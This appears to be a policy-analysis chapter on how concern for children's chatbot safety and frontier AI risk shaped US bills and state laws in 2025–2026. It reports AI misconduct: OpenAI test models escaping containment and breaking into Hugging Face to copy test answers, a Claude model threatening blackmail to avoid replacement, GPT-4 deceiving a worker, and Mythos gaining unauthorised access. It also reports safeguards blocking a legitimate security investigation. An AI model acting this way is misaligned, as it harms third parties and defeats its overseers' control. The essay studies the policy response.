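State legislators had introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety by August 2026, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose 2026). Ambrose criticises many of the bills for copying age checks and bans from social media policy. Companies are helping to draft some of the new rules, and *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue 2026) found that they were trying to have some of their main products exempted.

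In January 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in four other cases in Colorado, New York and Texas, according to ABC 17 News. The court filings did not disclose the terms. The settlements may compensate the families, but no jury will weigh the evidence in public.

The number of cases against OpenAI kept growing, and each new complaint renews attention to the story. That same month, a San Francisco judge ordered 13 suits, including the Raines', to be coordinated, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). In August another judge was still approving the lawyers who would lead the plaintiffs' side, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported.

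### A bill on advanced AI, thirteen days later

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S.2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), on September 29, 2025, thirteen days after the hearing. The bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a programme for testing advanced AI systems. It covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold that President Biden's 2023 order had used for most models.

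Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over materials such as a model's code, training data and weights (the numbers it learns in training). Anyone who released a covered system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Testers would look for signs of loss of control, use as a weapon by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming", which the bill defines as deceiving a system's designers or operators.

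Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. It would also prepare options for controlling superintelligence, possibly including nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill is weaker than its fines suggest. It bars developers from releasing a model if they withhold information or refuse to take part, but it does not require the model to pass. A company could cooperate fully, receive an alarming report and release the model anyway, at least until Congress acted on the department's recommendations.

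S.2938 does not mention children. Its definition of loss of control includes a system that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators", so a large model that broke its developer's rules on self-harm might count. The sponsors did not point this out. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), published by his office, Senator Hawley justified the bill on grounds of national security, civil liberties and jobs. Blumenthal's argument was closer to the parents' complaint. He said that companies had rushed out unsafe and often poorly tested products, but he did not mention children either. A memo quoted in Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) listed loss of control and use by adversaries among the risks the programme would study.

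Hawley could easily have used the argument about children in his case for testing advanced models, but he left it out. He used it instead for the AI LEAD Act, which he and Durbin introduced the next day and which would let people sue over harmful AI systems as they would over defective products. In his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), he compared AI to a toy car that breaks and injures a child.

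The dates also make it less likely that the suicides led to S.2938. The two senators had published their licensing framework thirteen months before Garcia sued. They introduced the bill thirteen days after the hearing, which is very little time to draft something so technical. The hearing may have affected when they introduced it, but their interest in the subject was older. Both men distrust large technology companies, which would explain why they worked on both problems even if neither problem had drawn their attention to the other.

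Some people treated children's chatbot safety and the testing of frontier models as one subject. The Los Angeles television station KTLA described the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S.2938) as a bill to stop chatbots from targeting children, apparently confusing it with the GUARD Act. Senator Blackburn combined the two subjects deliberately in a draft bill. The contents page published by her office lists children's online safety, the GUARD Act and an "advanced artificial intelligence evaluation program", the last under headings that match those of S.2938. Senators who voted for such a package to protect children would also be voting to test frontier models. The draft is better evidence than the thirteen-day gap that concern about children could lead to action on frontier models, though it doesn't commit anyone to vote for it.

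### Committee time and campaign effort

The argument for displacement starts with how much work legislators put into chatbots and children. Hawley's subcommittee had heard from Meta whistleblowers about harm to children a week before the parents testified. The document demands, the GUARD Act and the liability bill followed within six weeks. House members spent months negotiating their package, and state legislators had their own bills to consider. Senators have few staff who can draft technology bills, and those staff can't spend the hours they put into age checks on frontier models.

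The two Hawley–Blumenthal bills also fared differently. The GUARD Act cleared its committee in six months with no votes against it. Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a page stored in June 2026, lists the other bill's latest action as its referral to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced.

But the bills went to different committees. The GUARD Act went to the Judiciary Committee, where both sponsors sit, while S.2938 went to a committee chaired by Ted Cruz, the leading supporter of a ban on state AI laws. The sponsors' 2023 licensing proposal had also failed to advance, although no bill on children and chatbots was competing with it then. S.2938 would probably have stalled even without the GUARD Act. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the sponsors cited rogue AI agents when they pressed for a vote on S.2938 in September 2026.

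The remedies provide a better argument for displacement. The parents had asked for tests before release, which could have led to wider rules for AI developers. But the GUARD Act's main provisions are a ban on AI companions for minors, disclosure requirements and criminal penalties. Torney had also recommended mandatory safety testing. When Britt asked for one priority, though, Torney answered, "Robust age assurance and no AI companions for minors." Age limits were familiar from social media and pornography laws, and they were easier to explain than a testing regime. Once campaigners and senators had settled on them, the bill moving fastest through the Senate did little about how companies test their models.

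Families also put pressure on Congress that supporters of S.2938 could not match. Parents stood beside Hawley at the launch of the GUARD Act and watched the committee vote on it. People campaigning on catastrophic risk are at a disadvantage because they have no bereaved parents to bring to a hearing. This isn't displacement, though, because Garcia and Raine became campaigners after their sons died and would probably not have campaigned for frontier testing otherwise.

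Congress paid slightly more attention to catastrophic risk in the weeks after the hearing because one bill, S.2938, covered loss of control. There is little evidence that the parents' testimony caused the increase, and no clear evidence that work on child safety prevented a larger one.

### Common ground between the campaigns

In its report on the September 2025 hearing, the IAPP, a professional association for people who work on privacy and AI governance, wrote that common ground was growing between children's safety advocates and AI safety groups. The Future of Life Institute welcomed both SB 243 and SB 53, California's law on large AI developers.

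Common Sense Media and researchers who look for dangerous abilities in frontier models both want access for outside testers. In *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney, Common Sense Media*, Torney (2025) told Senator Chris Coons that independent safety testing was essential and that companies' terms of service left researchers unsure of their legal position. Frontier-model researchers have asked for legal protection for the same reason.

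Both groups also depend on state law while Congress is stuck. At the hearing, Amy Klobuchar asked whether any witness supported stopping states from regulating AI, and none did. A broad ban on state AI regulation could have blocked both SB 243 and SB 53. The House's 2026 package does not override state AI laws, although PYMNTS reported that senators were expected to reopen the question.

The two campaigns also share an argument about trust. Senator Blumenthal said at the vote on the GUARD Act that experience with social media had taught Congress not to let companies regulate themselves, according to his office. A company that played down the danger its chatbot posed to a child might also play down the danger of its next model. But the campaigns can still want different laws, because an age check does not address the risk of a model escaping its developer's control, and testing for that risk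 would not have helped Setzer.

The clearest spillover came in court, where eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, four months after Florida did. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the main charge is that OpenAI made false claims of safety, especially to parents, and that many of the arguments follow the states' earlier cases against Meta. The complaints describe chatbots that encouraged suicide and violence and collected children's data.

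The same complaints accuse OpenAI of breaking a pledge to devote more computing power to safety research and of releasing models after too little testing. They also cite the danger of AI agents committing computer crimes or deceiving users, and OpenAI's admissions about the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Iowa added a separate count over how the company tests autonomous agents.

The states sued after the Hugging Face attack, so the suicides alone do not explain why the complaints include those agents. Anger over harm to children had already led to lawsuits against OpenAI, and the states had a legal strategy from suing Meta, but the attack gave them something new to add. Iowa's claim may also be harder to ignore than S.2938 has been, because a committee can leave a bill untouched for years, while a judge will have to address the claim unless Iowa drops it or settles.

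## Frontier AI rules made without a disaster

On September 29, 2025, the day Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill on testing advanced AI models, California's governor signed a law on such models. The law is meant to prevent single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. No frontier model had caused such an incident. New York followed with its own law in December, and in June 2026 the federal government began to influence when companies release their strongest models. Catastrophic risk can therefore reach the policy agenda, and even lead to legislation, without a harmful event. But all of these measures were weaker than their supporters first proposed.

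### A bill that began with a conversation

No accident prompted SB 1047, California's first attempt at frontier AI rules. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* traces part of the bill's origin to a woman who got to talk to a state senator about AI and worked out her pitch in the car on the way to his office. Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill in 2024. The groups that campaigned for it were Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which is linked to the nonprofit behind the 2023 extinction statement.

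The bill covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to write safety protocols before training such a model and be able to shut it down completely, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill's successor. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Outside auditors would have checked their compliance, and a new state board would have issued guidance. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to find out whether customers meant to train a covered model.

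Under the bill, a first offence could have cost a developer up to 10% of what it had spent on computing power to train the model, and a repeat offence up to 30%. The state attorney general could also have held developers liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, exactly a year before he signed its successor. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) still wrote, "We cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe." He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it did not account for how people used the models. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science".

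Newsom also wrote that SB 1047 had "magnified the conversation" about threats from AI. A controversial bill can attract some of the attention that an event would, because companies, researchers and reporters have to take a position on it. The three campaign groups made the same point on the day of the veto, in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), though they had an obvious reason to look for success in a defeat.

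### What supporters offered instead of victims

Newsom's demand for evidence is hard to meet when the harm hasn't happened. After the veto, he asked a group of experts for a report, which they published in June 2025. The group's leaders were the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

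The experts advised legislators to focus on marginal risk, the danger beyond what people already accept from older technology such as search engines. They also compared AI companies with tobacco companies, which hid their knowledge that smoking caused lung cancer. AI companies know the most about what their own models can do, so the experts recommended requiring them to disclose more of what they know and report serious incidents. This made Newsom's demand for evidence a reason to pass a law, since a disclosure rule would produce some of the evidence he found missing.

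The Assembly committee's analysis adds a list of experiments. Students at MIT used chatbots to identify four pathogens that might cause a pandemic in less than an hour of work. Researchers changed a drug-discovery system to search for toxicity, and it generated 40,000 possible chemical weapons in six hours. During a test, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker and told them it was a person with poor eyesight. In another test, Anthropic's Claude 4 threatened to blackmail an engineer who was about to replace it.

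These results are weaker evidence than a disaster, and the committee acknowledged that experts disagreed about the risk from deceptive AI. The MIT exercise had no comparison group of students using only a search engine, so it could not measure marginal risk. The blackmail took place in a scenario that Anthropic's researchers had written. Still, legislators could cite these findings without defending a prediction about human extinction.

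In New York, State Senator Andrew Gounardes made a similar case for the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Alex Bores sponsored in the Assembly. In the press release *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025), he cited OpenAI's finding that its latest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat and was "on the cusp" of helping novices. He also mentioned surveillance in China and scams run from Cambodia, which were real cases of misuse but did not come close to causing mass casualties. He opened the release by asking parents whether they would let a child ride in a car without a seatbelt.

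### How SB 53 became acceptable

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, is mainly about disclosure. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

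SB 53 leaves the content of the framework to the company. Unlike SB 1047, it does not ban releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. A company can disclose an alarming test result and release the model anyway without violating SB 53, as long as it follows its own framework. The Assembly committee called this a "very light-touch approach".

The bill also became weaker in the legislature. The state Senate had passed an earlier version 37 to 0, and the Assembly committee had approved it 10 to 0, but the committee lists many later concessions to opponents. Legislators removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. However, the definition of a catastrophe became broader,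 going from more than 100 deaths in the committee's earlier analysis to more than 50.

These changes resemble what Kingdon called softening. Anthropic supported SB 53, telling legislators that it avoided the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates" and would formalise what Anthropic and other leading laboratories already did. Industry groups such as TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce still wanted changes, arguing that a revenue threshold would miss small companies with dangerous models, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. Newsom's experts had made the same point. The objection is a good one, though the same groups also called a $1 million fine excessive.

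SB 53's supporters included AI safety organisations and labour unions, but also Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and ParentsTogether Action, which all campaign on harm to children. The bill does little for children directly, so these groups' support suggests that concern about a present harm can bring allies to a bill about catastrophe, although signing a list of supporters takes little effort.

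SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states. Few states had shown much interest in the subject. In Grossmann's *Making AI policy* (2025), the political scientist Chinnu Parinandi, who studied 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022, said that legislators treated AI as "a fairly normal policy problem".

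### New York and the reporting of incidents

New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing nearly all of it with the text of SB 53, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Legislators won back a few provisions before she signed the act on December 19. She signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

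| | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing power for training | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and over $500 million in annual revenue | Same as SB 53 |
| Incidents to report | Critical harm, or certain incidents that show an increased risk of it | Mostly incidents that have already hurt someone | Nearly the same as SB 53 |
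| Deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| In force | 90 days after signing | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

In both states, a developer that finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell the authorities. Unlike California's law, New York's creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. Bores took the result as proof that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety".

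The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. Under the bill that New York's legislature passed, a developer would have had to report certain incidents even if nobody had been hurt: a model acting without a user's request, the theft or escape of a model's weights, unauthorised use, or a critical failure of a model's controls. The main limit, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, was that the incident had to provide "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. An earlier print of the bill on the New York State Senate's website defined such harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

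SB 53 lists four kinds of incident, and three of them require actual harm:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to produce such behaviour.

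California legislators had narrowed some of these categories late in the process to cover only incidents that result in harm. Stealing a frontier model's weights would not meet the definition unless someone was hurt as a result. Gounardes had named theft by a "malicious actor" as a reason for the reporting rule.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models fell below both states' thresholds. "They have made the bar so high for anything to qualify," Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a think tank, told Booth (2026) in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*. Bores blamed lobbying and said the legislature's version would have required OpenAI to report the attack. The text of that version supports him, since it covered models that act on their own. It would also have been in force by July if Hochul had signed it unchanged in December. The final version does not apply until 2027.

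Supporters of these laws had no disaster to point to, and the laws that passed mostly require reports after people have been hurt. In California, the public is unlikely to learn of a reported failure when officials do, which could affect future agendas. The reports go to the Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public-records law, and legislators receive an anonymised summary once a year from 2027. A serious failure could remain known only to the company and that office until someone leaked it.

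### The vote that kept states free to act

SB 53 might have had a much harder time if the US Senate had not voted on July 1, 2025 to remove a provision from President Trump's budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz had added the provision to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. To fit it into a budget bill, he tied it to federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure, so states that enforced their AI laws could have lost funding. California could still have passed SB 53, but it might have lost a lot of federal money. Opponents warned that the whole $42 billion broadband programme was at risk, not just $500 million of new money, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025).

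The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. Two days before the vote, on June 29, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the provision's most vocal Republican critic, agreed to a compromise with Cruz. It would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted laws on children's online safety and on people's names, images and likenesses. But states would have had to show that even those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, Axios reported.

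That night LawAI published an analysis suggesting the exemptions might not work, and advocacy groups sent it to Senate leaders. Steve Bannon and the conservative lawyer Mike Davis reportedly called Blackburn's office. On Monday she withdrew her support for the compromise, saying the text could let technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She then joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in an amendment to delete the whole provision. Cruz said his compromise would have "passed easily" with Blackburn's support, but he too voted for the deletion (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

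Almost everyone who argued against the ban in public talked about present harms. Blackburn told the Senate that states were the ones protecting children and entertainers. Cantwell mentioned robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving vehicles. Megan Garcia, whose son had died after months of talking to Character.AI's chatbots, wrote to Congress that a ban would let companies create products that encourage suicide. Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) reported that Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, said afterwards that Congress would not "sell out our kids and local communities". Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who worries mainly about catastrophe, wrote in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* that fears of catastrophe "were not expressed aloud almost at all", though he noticed one exception, the podcaster Joe Rogan.

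Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* goes further and speculates that a ban aimed only at laws like SB 1047 would have passed. Blackburn's behaviour supports this. Her compromise with Cruz would still have discouraged states from passing laws on frontier models, and she abandoned it only when she came to doubt its protections for children and artists.

The ban's defeat also had other causes. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, and many of them would have resisted any federal limit on their states' powers. The broadband money gave rural states a separate reason to object. Some of the 99 senators may not have felt strongly about the matter. Mowshowitz relays policy analyst Neil Chilson's account that senators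 voted almost unanimously to save face once the provision was going to fail.

People concerned about catastrophe also did much of the organising. Transformer credits Encode, LawAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation with building the coalition that may have changed Blackburn's mind. Encode had campaigned for SB 1047 and was then sponsoring SB 53, a bill about mass casualties. It helped win a fight over the interests of children and singers, and that win also protected SB 53.

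This resembles spillover, because concern about AI's present harms helped produce a law about catastrophic risk. But attention to catastrophic risk barely rose in the Senate. Alarm over present harms kept states free to make their own AI laws, and a small group already paying attention to catastrophic risk used that freedom three months later.

### Mythos and the federal measures of June 2026

The federal government moved faster than the states in the months after Anthropic warned about its own product. In April 2026 the company restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of what it described as a leap in hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations to find and fix weaknesses in their software. On June 9 it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its announcement, *Claude Fable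 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), described safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models were available again on July 1. The same month, an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. These dates come from Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

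An earlier plan for an order had been more demanding, with a voluntary review of up to 90 days, three times as long as the later order allowed. According to the newsletter *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*, the White House invited the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI to a signing ceremony, then cancelled it after Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and a third person intervened. If that account is right, the government was willing to act on advanced models without a disaster, but three people were able to stop the plan in a night.

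The case that Mythos prompted these steps rests mainly on timing. It is stronger for the export controls, because the department acted against Anthropic three days after the company launched Mythos-class models. The capabilities of those models were very probably the issue. For the executive order, the timing suggests a link but does not establish a motive. By June other companies were also preparing stronger models, and the government asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 as well. The administration has made its reasoning hard to check. In early November it was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

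The measures went further in practice than the word "voluntary" suggests. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's analysis describes the result as a licensing system in all but name. Although Congress had never enacted the licences that Sam Altman proposed in 2023, the executive branch came close to them using powers it already had, without a fatal disaster.

### A warning without victims

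A company's announcement that its own model is dangerous fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event poorly. Such an announcement does reveal the possibility of future harm, and the Mythos announcement was unusual, but Anthropic knew about the danger first and chose when and how to describe it. Nobody was hurt, so there were no victims to testify before a committee or appear with a senator. Most outsiders could not test the model and had to take the company's word for what it could do.

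The episode that came closest to an accident also became known through Anthropic's own account. The company disclosed in April that its model Mythos had gained unauthorised access during internal use. Booth reports that Anthropic found out because the model emailed a researcher.

An announcement can still have advantages that a viral failure lacks. The organisations that received Mythos could see what it did to their software, and computer security professionals are better placed to persuade officials than people who have read about a strange chatbot. The politics are closer to those of earthquakes than of oil spills, because computer security, like earthquake policy, has a standing community of experts.

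Senators dealt with Grok's posts by writing letters, but hacking is also a matter of national security, so the Commerce Department could use export controls without waiting for space on the Senate's calendar. This is faster, but a decision that one department makes in private can also be reversed in private, and the department's restrictions on Anthropic lasted 19 days.

Government officials paid more attention to catastrophic risk, but mainly to the risk of misuse. Officials who worry that a model could help someone attack a power grid don't necessarily worry that people might lose control of it, even though the lunchtime email pointed to the second problem.

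Many people suspect that such announcements are marketing. A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell also implies that it is very powerful. Gebru and her colleagues warned in 2023 that fear and hype about AI go together. Anthropic competes for customers and investors, so it had a motive to exaggerate.

Outside evidence supports about half of Anthropic's claims about Mythos. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. An attacker needs both skills, but a model that only exploits known flaws faster still endangers organisations that are slow to install fixes.

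Anthropic's conduct also fits poorly with a pure sales campaign. It kept Mythos Preview from most paying customers, and the government then forced it to withdraw its best models days after launching them. A company might hold back a model for the publicity, but it is unlikely to have wanted a forced withdrawal. Its motives matter less to policy than whether the claim was true, and for two months much of the public had little evidence beyond Anthropic's own statements.

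## The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face kept its own record of the damage, whereas Anthropic's earlier warnings about Mythos had rested largely on Anthropic's account of its own product.

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had switched off some of their usual safeguards and put them in a test environment that was supposed to keep them off the open internet. The models escaped, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to copy them. No one had told them to do this, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*.

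### Five days without a culprit

*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack to July 9–13. Hugging Face detected the intruders and shut them out. On July 16, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole intrusion. The company had informed law enforcement but did not know which model was responsible. It thought the attacker might have used a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or a freely downloadable model without safeguards.

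That weekend, OpenAI employees began to see signs that their models had escaped from the test, according to Reuters reporting that Forlini cites. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attackers were its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had released that month, and a more capable unreleased model. In an update on July 28, it added that it had never meant to release the second model and had deactivated it. The models had also got into four accounts on four other services.

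OpenAI's disclosure showed that the company had lost track of its own models. For the five days before that, the attack had looked like the work of criminals with a powerful tool.

### How well the attack fits the definition

The attack was less sudden for specialists than for the public. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, writes that expert assessments and tests of hacking ability had led the research group Epoch AI to expect that frontier models could carry out such an attack. An OpenAI employee told Booth that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. On July 20, the day before it admitted the attack, OpenAI revealed that it had shut down another internal model after it escaped its test environment.

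Such attacks were also rare at first. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026) reported that OpenAI called this one the first known autonomous AI cyberattack. But OpenAI expected such incidents to become more common, and Anthropic soon found that its models had escaped too. By the end of September, AI companies had disclosed several more cases, some involving government websites. If Birkland is right that frequent events stop focusing attention, later escapes will have to do more damage to get the same response.

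The harm was small, and no consumer was hurt. The OpenAI models reached a limited set of Hugging Face's internal datasets and some credentials, but the company found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets. They ran potentially destructive commands in a mode that only simulates the result. The attack therefore qualifies as a focusing event mainly because it revealed the possibility of future harm. Booth points out that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. The harm fell on a definable group, the companies whose systems the models entered and the developers who depend on those companies.

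The last condition is that the public and policymakers learn of the event at the same time, and the attack meets it only because two companies chose to disclose what happened. Officials don't seem to have known much earlier than the public. Hugging Face told law enforcement first, but it could not yet say who was responsible. On July 23 the White House was still only monitoring the matter, according to *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (Revell, 2026).

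OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose its models' role, since the attack fell below the reporting thresholds in California and New York. If it had kept quiet, the public would still have known about the break-in but might never have learned that the models had escaped from a test at one of the world's best-known AI companies, the fact that made the break-in relevant to catastrophic risk.

### A kill switch bill with an earlier date

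On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) called the danger of advanced models "no longer theoretical" and gave the Hugging Face attack as its first example.

The copy of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on Lieu's website is time-stamped 1:07 p.m. on July 13, three days before Hugging Face's notice and eight before OpenAI named its models, as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, also noted. The sponsors therefore cannot have drafted the bill in response to the public news. One supporter quoted in their press release praised them for acting "before a crisis forces the question".

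The bill would require the largest AI developers to keep the technical ability to slow down, suspend or shut off their models. They would have 15 days to report certain serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security, which could order a shutdown. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day.

The sponsors presented the bill as an answer to the attack, but the bill may not cover attacks of this kind. It counts an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses), and OpenAI's models were undergoing a test when they escaped. A lawyer could argue that the test stopped being structured once the models were inside another company's servers, but the bill does not settle the point.

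A kill switch would also have been of little use until OpenAI realised the models were loose, which took several days, so better monitoring would have helped more. On Kingdon's account, this kind of mismatch is likely when a solution is older than the event. By August 6, Lieu was citing further hacks as a reason to pass the bill that year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

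Lieu used the attack to argue for tighter control of powerful models, but others used it to argue for sharing them more widely. Hugging Face had tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's models, but the models' safeguards blocked much of the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker. The company used a freely downloadable Chinese model instead. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, concluded that AI safety needs openness and "broad access to AI for every defender". The chipmaker Nvidia then launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open security tools, Platformer reported.

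### The employees' letter

On July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. In the letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they warned that their employers might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

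The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had spoken to many of them and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause", only the option of one later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

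It is harder to tell whether the letter was written before the attack than whether the bill was. The organisers were probably preparing the letter before July 21, but there is no proof. It is dated only "July 2026" and does not mention Hugging Face. Anthropic had already argued, in research published in June, that the world lacked the tools to pace AI development, and it cited that research when it endorsed the letter. Seven days is also a short time to agree on a text and collect more than a thousand names from rival companies.

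*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), an article in the student newspaper The Stanford Review, alleges that people connected to effective altruism ran a premeditated campaign that used both the letter and the attack. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time, and many of its members worry about AI. The article reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, and it traces their leaders' past jobs, donations and funders.

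These connections show who helped, but not that anyone planned the campaign around the attack. Encode had been campaigning for frontier AI laws since SB 1047, so its involvement is unsurprising. Wang also says Lieu drafted the kill switch bill in direct response to the attack, but the time stamp contradicts this.

The attack changed how people read the letter. Wildeford mentioned the escape when he said the letter almost read "like a call for help". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, writes that before the attack he thought it was too early to force companies to slow down, but afterwards he thought OpenAI in particular might have to stop some of its work until it had fixed its models' behaviour. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) said on July 30 that momentum for a pause or a way to pace AI had reached "a historic tipping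 point".

About 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's signed the letter, according to a count that Mowshowitz reproduces. The letter still had unusually senior support, partly because its wording was mild. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks advanced AI may well kill everyone, complained that the letter was "softpedaling". He suspected that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models that hack other companies, while many signatories meant the end of humanity.

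If Soares is right, the phrase let the signatories connect an incident people had just read about to a risk that many find far-fetched, which is one way an event can produce spillover. The 2025 statement on superintelligence had far more signatures but no recent event for readers to connect it to. The comparison is imperfect, because the 2026 letter also asked for less and came from people inside the companies.

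### What the investigators found

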